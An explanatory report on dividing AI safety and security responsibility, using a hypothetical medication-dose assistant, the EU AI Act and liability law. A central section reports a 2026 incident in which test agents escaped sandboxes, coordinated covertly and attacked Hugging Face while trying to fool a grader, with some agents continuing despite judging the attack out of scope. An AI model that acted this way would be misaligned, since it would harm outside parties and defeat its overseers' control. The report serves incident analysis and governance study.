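Nuclear power has the strongest connection between safety and security rules, on paper. The medical arrangement is probably a more practical model for AI products sold to the public, because it doesn't depend on the state to define the attacker and it includes a duty to keep fixing weaknesses after sale. The Germanwings crash is a warning against relying on any such arrangement to deal with people who are authorized to be inside the boundary.

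### Products with a stated use

Regulators in all four sectors oversee systems that have a specific purpose, though they don't all approve them in advance. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, steps in when something goes wrong, as it did with the Jeep. But NHTSA knew what a Jeep was for and what would happen if its brakes stopped working on a highway. There is no comparable description of what a general-purpose AI model is for or what would happen if it failed.

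In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because it assesses a product where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. If the same robot is used in a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they go near it. Developers of general-purpose models mostly practise "upstream" safety, testing what a model is capable of before anyone has decided where to use it.

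Capabilities do not fit easily into the older vocabulary. Google DeepMind, for example, watches for models that can acquire resources and run extra copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues point out that such copies might help a criminal, search for signs of cancer or draw pictures of cats, and that someone working downstream would need to know which before calling the capability a benefit or a risk. This is a fair point about classification, but it is less persuasive as advice to a developer, who may have good reason to worry about a model that copies itself without permission even if nobody yet knows what the copies will do.

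The car industry has a way to assess a part before its use is known. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context" by analysing it independently of any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues doubt that this could be a template for general-purpose models, with the developer stating its assumptions and each customer checking whether they hold. Their doubt comes partly from an electric motor for cars that one of them advised on. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all the possible arrangements turned out to be harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor had positions, so nobody is likely to work through them all.

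Some of the older methods still apply to AI. McDermid and colleagues suggest borrowing the concept of a *common mode failure*, in which several protections fail in the same way at once. A developer might put two filters around a chatbot and count them as two barriers. If both are built on the same underlying model, a request that fools one may well fool the other. An aircraft engineer would want evidence that the filters are independent, which is reasonable to ask for even when nobody knows what the chatbot will be used for.

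The sectors' rules apply more fully once someone builds a product with a definite purpose. The supplier of the dose assistant could specify the users, patients and drugs it is meant for, and could test whether an outdated patient weight or an intruder would lead to an overdose. To do this well, the supplier would need to know how the model was trained and when it will change. Traditional safety analysis depends on seeing the design, but a supplier that rents a model over the internet may see only its answers. If the model's developer replaced it overnight with a new version, the supplier would have tested a component that was no longer in the product.

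## How should intrusions by AI systems be classified?

A component that changes overnight may also start doing things nobody asked for. In 2026, AI developers discovered that *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' computers during tests. The agents did something that would have been a crime if a person had done it, but no person had meant it to happen. These cases therefore differ from the dose assistant's overdose, which came from a wrong number, and from the poisoner's crime, which he planned.

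### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack.

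OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Each agent received a target program and one specified weakness, which it had to use to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions ruled out other routes. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, names two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with its safeguards on. The other was an internal research model, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, which OpenAI never intended to release.

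OpenAI ran each agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found that they could leave each other messages there, and some reached the internet.

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

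OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents involved.

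The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems six days later and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

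### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were looking for solutions. To Wijk and colleagues, however, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated grader worked, so that the agents could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

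The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the investigators had each agent's main motive classified, about 60 percent fell under the grader and about 30 percent under solutions or records. The agents attacked another company to get around such a grader, but OpenAI's version of the test did not have one. They could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

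These percentages are rough. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

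There is better evidence that many agents recognised they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this *social engineering*, or manipulating a person to gain access. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

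### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues report that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so this behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's research model.

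California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The complaint mentions Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and the RubyGems code repository. It also describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

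### An accident for one company and an attack on another

If the direction of harm separates safety from security, the Hugging Face intrusion was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed an outside party, and a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed from outside. Both classifications are correct, and each company needs the one that describes its own failure.

OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The classification of that damage depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

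| System being analysed | Damage to Hugging Face | Damage to OpenAI's infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| The agents alone | Safety | Safety |
| OpenAI, including its agents and computers | Safety | Neither, because one part of the system harmed another |
| Hugging Face | Security | Outside the analysis |

The "neither" entry is a gap in the definition by direction, which assumes that harm crosses the system's boundary. If a company treats its agents as part of the system, as is natural when they run on its own computers, it needs another way to describe an agent that attacks the rest of the system.

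The definition by intent doesn't settle how to classify the intrusion because it doesn't specify whose intent counts. If only people's intentions matter, the intrusion was an accident. OpenAI says it did not intend the agents' actions, and The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If an agent's written plans count as intentions, the intrusion was deliberate, though it is less clear that the agents intended harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but an agent can intend to break into a system without intending to damage it.

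The software developer Simon Willison files the case under "accidental cyberattacks" on his weblog (Willison (2026)). The phrase is a reasonable summary, though it sounds contradictory, because OpenAI caused the attack on Hugging Face by accident.

When choosing defences against an intrusion, it is more useful to ask whether the source of the harm searches and adapts than whether it has intentions. Eve, the eavesdropper in Lin and colleagues' example, was harder to stop than random noise because she looked for a way around the protection. Hundreds of agents that try different routes and share whatever works are hard to stop for the same reason, whether or not they intend anything. Hugging Face could therefore defend itself without settling the question of intent.

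### Tests that were not closed

The people who ran the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic mistakenly treated the test environments as closed, when they were connected to the real internet. A safety claim about an attack-capable model in an isolated environment doesn't apply to the same model when it can reach outside systems.

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection in these tests. OpenAI concludes that this is not enough when an agent can reach a shared service that has its own connections. The system boundary therefore had to include every service the agents could use, including the one that supplied packages. An analyst who drew the boundary around an individual sandbox would have concluded that the sandbox was closed.

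OpenAI also relied on the sandbox to make it reasonable to run the models without their usual filters, so the sandbox's failure removed that justification as well as the containment. By OpenAI's own early estimate, the instructions and software it uses in its public products can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These safeguards offer limited help with testing, since a developer sometimes has to remove them to find out what a model can do.

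The assumption that the agents were isolated from one another was just as important. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, two will find one. If the agents are isolated, only those two get out. If 1,200 of them share a message board, all 1,200 may get out. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An assessor who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would have missed this.

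Claims about who was breached depend on where the system boundary is drawn, as the case of Modal, a cloud computing company, illustrates. OpenAI's agents took over a sandbox that one of Modal's customers had set up and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters, in remarks that Willison reproduces, that neither the company's platform nor its isolation was compromised. That can be true even if the customer was hacked, because the customer's sandbox is outside the boundary that Modal promises to defend.

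### What the companies and states said about fault

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The investigators agree that impossible tasks helped drive the agents towards cheating, and say that ExploitGym's builders included those tasks unintentionally.

The word "unexpected" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own chronology. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen both the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In STPA, this would be an unsafe control action because nobody gave a necessary command. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found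 that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says its incident responders did not know about the message board in early July, or did not appreciate its significance. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general goes further and calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging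 Face in particular, but by July it had good reason to expect another escape.

### Safety failure, insider threat or loss of control?

The best reason to treat such an intrusion as a safety failure is that the developer controls most of its causes. OpenAI chose the tasks, trained the models, built the sandbox and decided when to resume testing. Its review found that models had sometimes been rewarded in training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. A developer can also retrain a model, which it can't do with a human intruder. In early July, OpenAI repaired the package service but did not change the models, and they found another way out. Treating the problem as a safety failure would direct attention to the models' behaviour as well as the security flaw. The Decoder reports that METR wants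 independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address it.

The main objection is that many safety methods were designed for failures in which nothing is looking for gaps. An agent that gets past one barrier may then try to get past the next, and it may tell other agents how it got through. A safety team that relied on average failure rates would badly underestimate the risk.

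Security specialists already have methods for dealing with *insider threats*, meaning people who misuse access their organisation gave them. OpenAI's agents partly fit this description, because the first message board used login details that the company had supplied. The usual controls are to give each insider only the access the job requires, watch for unusual behaviour and never depend on a single barrier. These controls work even if nobody knows why an agent misbehaves or whether it has intentions. Much of OpenAI's plan consists of such controls, including separate layers of network isolation and automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

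But an employer can interview an employee, threaten to dismiss him and ask a colleague to watch him. A colleague is a much weaker check when both are copies of the same model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Requiring one agent to approve another's actions could therefore fail in the same way as two filters built on one model. Insider-threat programmes also exist mainly to protect the employer, so a developer might keep its own files safe and pay too little attention to an agent that was attacking somebody else.

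The remaining proposal is to make *loss of control* a separate class for cases in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to prevent or stop it. This would give companies a category for near misses, which they need if they are to learn from them before they become attacks. When agents began leaving notes for one another in May, nobody was hurt and no outsider had broken in, so neither a safety team nor a security team had an obvious reason to take charge. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident "a major warning shot".

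OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into safety or security incident categories. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its safety response plan, with triggers such as attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

The term "loss of control" is so broad that it applies both to an agent that contacts a chatbot and to 700 agents attacking a company. A count of incidents may combine the two, which makes California's figure of more than 80 hard to interpret. The term also explains little about causes. "Loss" suggests that OpenAI had control and then lost it, but its sandboxes had never isolated the agents as well as it thought. A separate class could also lead to a separate team, and each team might then assume that another is dealing with the problem.

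The label "loss of control" is more useful for deciding when to stop a test than for explaining what went wrong. A developer can treat it as a signal to stop, then investigate the event as a safety failure while applying insider-threat controls. The victim can still classify the event as an attack. An incident database could accommodate all these classifications if it also recorded whether the agent recognised that it was exceeding its task, and which boundary failed.

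On 27 June, the staff on call needed a rule for how to act before anyone had classified the incident. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its most serious alerts. It expects the teams it calls in to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

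## Who must assess and control each risk?

OpenAI could adopt its 30-minute rule because it ran the models, sandboxes and tests, and its staff could stop any of them. No single organisation has that much control over the dose assistant. The model's developer can retrain the model but never sees the hospital's records. The product company can change how often its copy of a patient's weight updates, but it can't hire a night pharmacist. The hospital can hire one or switch the assistant off, but it can't repair either supplier's software. It makes sense for each organisation to assess the parts it controls, since it knows them best and can act on what it finds. But each assessment leaves some things outside its boundary, and it holds only if someone else manages them.

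### Promises with conditions

Computer scientists who check large programs piece by piece use *assume–guarantee reasoning*. The maker of each piece makes a conditional promise: "if A is true, then I guarantee G". The three organisations behind the dose assistant might promise the following:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | The scales are accurate | The record contains the patient's actual weight |
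| **Product company** | The record contains the patient's actual weight | The request contains the weight now in the record |
| **Model developer** | The request contains the patient's actual weight | The suggested dose is right for the weight in the request |

These promises fit together, so if all three organisations keep them and the scales work, the dose is right for the patient. If one assumption has no matching guarantee, the dose could be wrong, however carefully each organisation tested its own part.

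On the night of the overdose, the product company's software did less than the table says, so the model developer's assumption was false.

### How a risk disappears

Suppose the model developer's documentation tells customers to check the data they send. The product company's manual says that a clinician must confirm every dose. The hospital's procedure says that doctors needn't enter the patient's weight again because the assistant takes it from the chart. The developer relies on the product company to catch an outdated weight, the product company relies on the doctor, and the hospital relies on the product company. All three can finish their risk assessments with nothing outstanding, even though none has taken on this risk.

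Probability estimates can also hide the gap. Suppose the patient's recorded weight is out of date in one request in 500. The product company expects doctors to miss one wrong weight in 50, so it predicts one overdose in 25,000 requests. The hospital expects the software to miss one in 50, so it makes the same prediction. If the doctors leave the check to the software and its designers left it to the doctors, nobody checks the weight, and the true rate is one overdose in 500 requests.

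*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" when an assessor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as if it settled the risk of the whole system.

The organisations may not know of one another. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes products built on a chatbot whose maker rents the underlying model from another company. An AI agent in a medical product might also consult a search engine while running, without the search company knowing that its results were being used there. The product company knows how the parts interact, and the model's developer knows which updates are coming and which flaws it has just found, but neither can easily tell which facts the other needs.

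### Five risks of the dose assistant

The three organisations could look for gaps by filling in one table together:

| Risk | Who can see it | Who can reduce it | Who accepts what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident:** the assistant uses an outdated weight | The product company knows the update schedule; the hospital knows how often staff correct weights | The product company, by fetching the current weight | The hospital, once the company has disclosed any remaining delay |
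| **Attack:** an intruder uses an old supplier account to change weights | Both security teams, from their access logs | The product company, by closing unused accounts; the hospital, by limiting what suppliers can change | The hospital, which owns the record |
| **Foreseeable misuse:** a doctor asks about a drug the company hasn't tested | The product company, from the requests it receives | The product company, by blocking untested drugs; the hospital, by training staff | The product company, which decides whether to sell the assistant with that risk |
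| **Changed component:** the developer replaces the model, and the new version rounds doses differently | The developer knows about the change; the product company can measure its effect on doses | The developer, by giving notice and keeping the old version available; the product company, by retesting | The product company |
| **Malicious insider:** an employee enters a false weight to obtain a harmful dose | The hospital, from its charts and drug stocks | The hospital, by requiring a second person for dangerous drugs; the product company, by capping doses | The hospital |

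The last column is the hardest to fill in because an organisation can accept a risk only if it knows about it and could refuse it. The hospital doesn't accept the risk of outdated weights just by signing a contract that never mentions the 3 a.m. update. Each row has only one organisation in that column because two organisations that share a decision may each think the other has made it. Patients are missing from the table although they bear all five risks, which is one reason to have a regulator.

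The risk from a component that changes later is easy to overlook because nothing is wrong on the day of the assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to treat the delivery of updates as a separate source of risk, citing CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A test of the dose assistant could, for instance, name the model version and expire when the developer replaced it, though the product company would still need to know about the replacement.

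### A part made for an unknown car

Car-parts suppliers make conditional promises like these when they develop a "safety element out of context" under ISO 26262. Suppose a company makes a chip that several carmakers might use in electric steering:

1. The supplier assumes a use. It writes down what the chip will do, which hazards depend on it and how strict the safety requirements will be.
2. It states what the rest of the car must do, such as cutting power to the steering motor within 20 milliseconds of an alarm from the chip.
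3. It develops and tests the chip against these assumed requirements.
4. It gives carmakers the assumptions along with the evidence, usually in a safety manual.
5. Each carmaker compares the assumptions with its actual car. If its switch takes 50 milliseconds to cut the power, it must change the switch, get the supplier to change the chip, or show that the delay is harmless in this car.

Until a carmaker has done the fifth step, the supplier's evidence shows only that the chip would be safe in an imaginary car.

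McDermid and colleagues object that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses. This rules out a manual for every use, but a developer could write one for a few common uses. A manual for calculating doses might list the assumptions that the customer sends requests in English, uses a named version of the model, and has a separate program block any dose above a fixed limit. A product company could confirm all three.

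The guarantee is harder to write than the assumptions. A chip supplier can measure how often identical chips burn out and give carmakers a failure rate. But Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the conditions recur. A model that misreads one drug's abbreviation may do so every time, so its average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail at a hospital that uses that drug daily. The developer would have to say which requests the model gets right, which developers can currently do only roughly.

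A developer might also protect itself by assuming too much. It can easily write that "a qualified person checks every answer", and a product company can truthfully reply that a doctor sees every dose. Somebody still has to measure how often a tired doctor catches a wrong one. The carmaker in the example has to time its switch, and a hospital could similarly insert known errors in a simulated ward and count how many the doctors catch.

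A safety manual for a general-purpose model would therefore contain few firm guarantees and many requirements for the customer, including outside checks like those Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Such a manual would still help a product company, because the company would learn what it has to build around the model.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns part of this division of work into law. Under the Act, the product company is the *provider* of an AI system, the hospital is its *deployer*, and the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the hospital were in the EU, the dose assistant would almost certainly be a *high-risk* system, because software that guides treatment is a medical device and usually needs approval from an outside body.

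The provider's duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions given in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Providers therefore set much of the system boundary themselves. Because sales material counts, a company that advertises the assistant to children's hospitals cannot restrict its intended purpose to adults through the manual alone.

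The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after sale, and take measures to address the risks. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

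Article 9 limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This is close to Leveson and Thomas's rule that the boundary should enclose what the designers control. The product company has to deal with its own outdated copy, but it doesn't have to fund a night pharmacist. It must still consider what training to expect of the staff and the context in which they will probably use the assistant, so it can't assume that the doctor will be alert. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign competent people to oversee the assistant. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

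The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but this wording does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider does. For a medical device, an outside body reviews the result, but the hospital has no say unless its contract gives it one.

The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes misuse resulting from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 mentions only human behaviour. The Act's explanatory notes (Recital 65) say that providers shouldn't need to give a system extra training to address foreseeable misuse, though the notes encourage it. This helps a product company that rents a model it can't retrain, and blocking untested drugs would probably do more good than extra training.

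### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

The Act covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 15*. One requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which includes the mistyped weight. Another requires them to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

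The provider is responsible for both, so it has to deal with an outdated weight as well as a forged one. The malicious employee is harder to classify. She has a valid account, so she isn't obviously an unauthorised third party, and entering a false number doesn't exploit a vulnerability in the usual sense. The product company could treat her action as foreseeable misuse under Article 9, but the hospital has better defences against it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems with Article 15 and with the corresponding rules for the largest models.

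The Act now explicitly assigns responsibility for one kind of deliberate misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it designed the system to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system for the purpose of generating such material.

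This is a good model for dividing responsibility for misuse because each party answers for what it controls. Weak safeguards don't excuse a user's misuse, and the provider remains responsible for those safeguards even when the user is at fault. The model also accounts for how a system is released. A provider that runs its system through a website can watch for abuse and may have to act on reports, while the explanatory notes allow for the fewer options a provider has once it has released its system for download.

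### When responsibility moves

Suppose the hospital cancels its contract and has doctors ask a general-purpose chatbot for doses instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The hospital would then have to do the risk management the product company used to do. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

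The chatbot's original provider must help the new provider. Since July 2026, the text has explicitly included technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes" in this duty. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the hospital with all the duties of a provider and nobody obliged to explain the chatbot's weaknesses.

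Under a separate paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking either duty. For large companies, these can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

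Schnurr doubts that a product company could sign such an agreement with every supplier, because it may not know who they all are. He recommends passing information along the chain instead. The product company would deal with the chatbot's maker, which would get what it needed from the model's developer. This is practical, but he acknowledges that the Act barely covers duties further up the chain, so one weak contract could block the information. For secrets such as unpatched weaknesses, he suggests that a trusted third party could check the supplier's evidence and report to the customer.

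He also recommends letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market their product for such uses or have knowingly accepted them. Without this, a search company might have duties relating to medical products it has never heard of. But the recommendation would also leave more customers in the hospital's position with the chatbot. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project behind his paper, though they aren't responsible for its contents. Microsoft sells AI models and cloud services to other businesses, so it would benefit from narrower duties for suppliers.

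### What model developers owe

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the format of its inputs and outputs, and facts about its training data. The list doesn't include error rates or known failure modes. The required information describes the model well but offers fewer guarantees than a chip's safety manual. A product company that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the regulator (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

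Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, those with *systemic risk*, must also test them against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely through the products built on it. Help with a biological weapon qualifies. Misreading drug abbreviations probably doesn't, even though the error could spread through hundreds of medical products, because it isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

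Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories set out in advance how much risk is acceptable and what they will do if a model exceeds that level. The code is voluntary, and the European Union notes in its 2026 amendments that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Following an official European standard would create one, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

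The duties begin at different times:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for new general-purpose models (older models have until August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of those models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as sorting job applications |
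| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including most medical devices |

The model's developer therefore already has duties under the Act, while those of the dose assistant's provider are almost two years away. Article 25 follows the high-risk timetable, so the duty to agree in writing on information and help will also not apply to the assistant until 2028. Until then, the hospital has to rely on medical device law and its contracts. Even after that date, the new duties will not apply to a design already on the market until somebody changes it significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing the model inside the assistant could well count as a significant change. The Commission may also relax particular duties for products already covered by laws that give equivalent protection, and it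 has until August 2027 to specify which.

### What developers keep and what they pass on

Developers' usage policies work much like the list of assumptions in a chip's safety manual. Annex XII requires developers to give these policies to the companies that build on their models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids tailored medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and it forbids automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review medical output before anyone relies on it, and requires customers to disclose their use of AI. Anthropic said when it announced the policy that these requirements apply to consumer services but not to dealings between businesses, so they might not cover an assistant sold to a hospital.

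AI companies use safety frameworks for the risks they manage themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also focuses on catastrophic risks. Both companies therefore assess and control the risk of rare disasters, which no single customer could assess, and leave most everyday errors in medicine, law or hiring to their customers.

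The division is reasonable where the customer has more control. OpenAI can't know which drugs a hospital stocks, and a product company can cap doses without OpenAI's help. The division works badly for flaws that only the developer can repair. If a model misreads a drug's abbreviation, each product company has to find the error and work around it separately, while one correction by the developer could protect all their patients. A developer could keep the rule about professional review and also publish the errors that customers report.

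Requiring a professional to review the output is also a weak safeguard unless somebody measures how well the review works. The doctor who accepted 420 milligrams was a licensed professional and saw the dose before the nurse gave it, so the assistant could have complied with both companies' policies that night.

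## Who is liable when misuse contributes to harm?

If the overdose had killed the baby, the parents could have sued the doctor, the hospital and both suppliers, regardless of what the suppliers' policies required. A court would have to decide who owed compensation and how much. The case would be harder if an intruder had changed the weight, because each supplier would say that the intruder was to blame. Misuse can end a supplier's liability, reduce it or leave it intact, depending on the country, the kind of misuse and often the jury.

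### Foreseeability, causation and comparative fault

Most lawsuits over injuries from AI rely on negligence, product liability or both. *Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care. According to Lawfare, a court would ask whether a developer had been careful enough in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining its system, and careless users can be negligent too. Under *strict product liability*, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

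American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an alert for sudden changes in a patient's weight would cost $20,000 a year and prevent a $10 million injury. If the yearly chance of that injury is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50,000 and the company should have installed the alert. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10,000 and the company could reasonably do without it. When the harm comes from an attacker, *P* is the very number that Ladkin thinks engineers cannot estimate.

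*Foreseeability* concerns whether a reasonable supplier would have expected this general kind of harm, even if it couldn't have predicted the details. *Causation* requires both that the harm would not have happened without the supplier's conduct and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to hold the supplier responsible. Someone else's later act can break that connection, and is then called a *superseding cause*.

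A deliberate crime may count as a superseding cause, but American law makes an important exception. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, says that if conduct is negligent because of the risk that someone else will act in a particular way, that act doesn't end the negligent party's liability, even if it is a crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can't escape liability merely because a burglar walked in, since burglars are the reason for having a lock. Guardrails on AI models similarly exist because some people will try to misuse the models.

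Under *comparative fault*, a jury divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose it assigns 80 percent of the responsibility for a $1 million injury to an intruder and 20 percent to the company that made the dose assistant. In some US states, the company would pay $200,000, and the family would never get the rest if nobody caught the intruder. In others, the company might have to pay the full amount and then try to recover $800,000 from the intruder.

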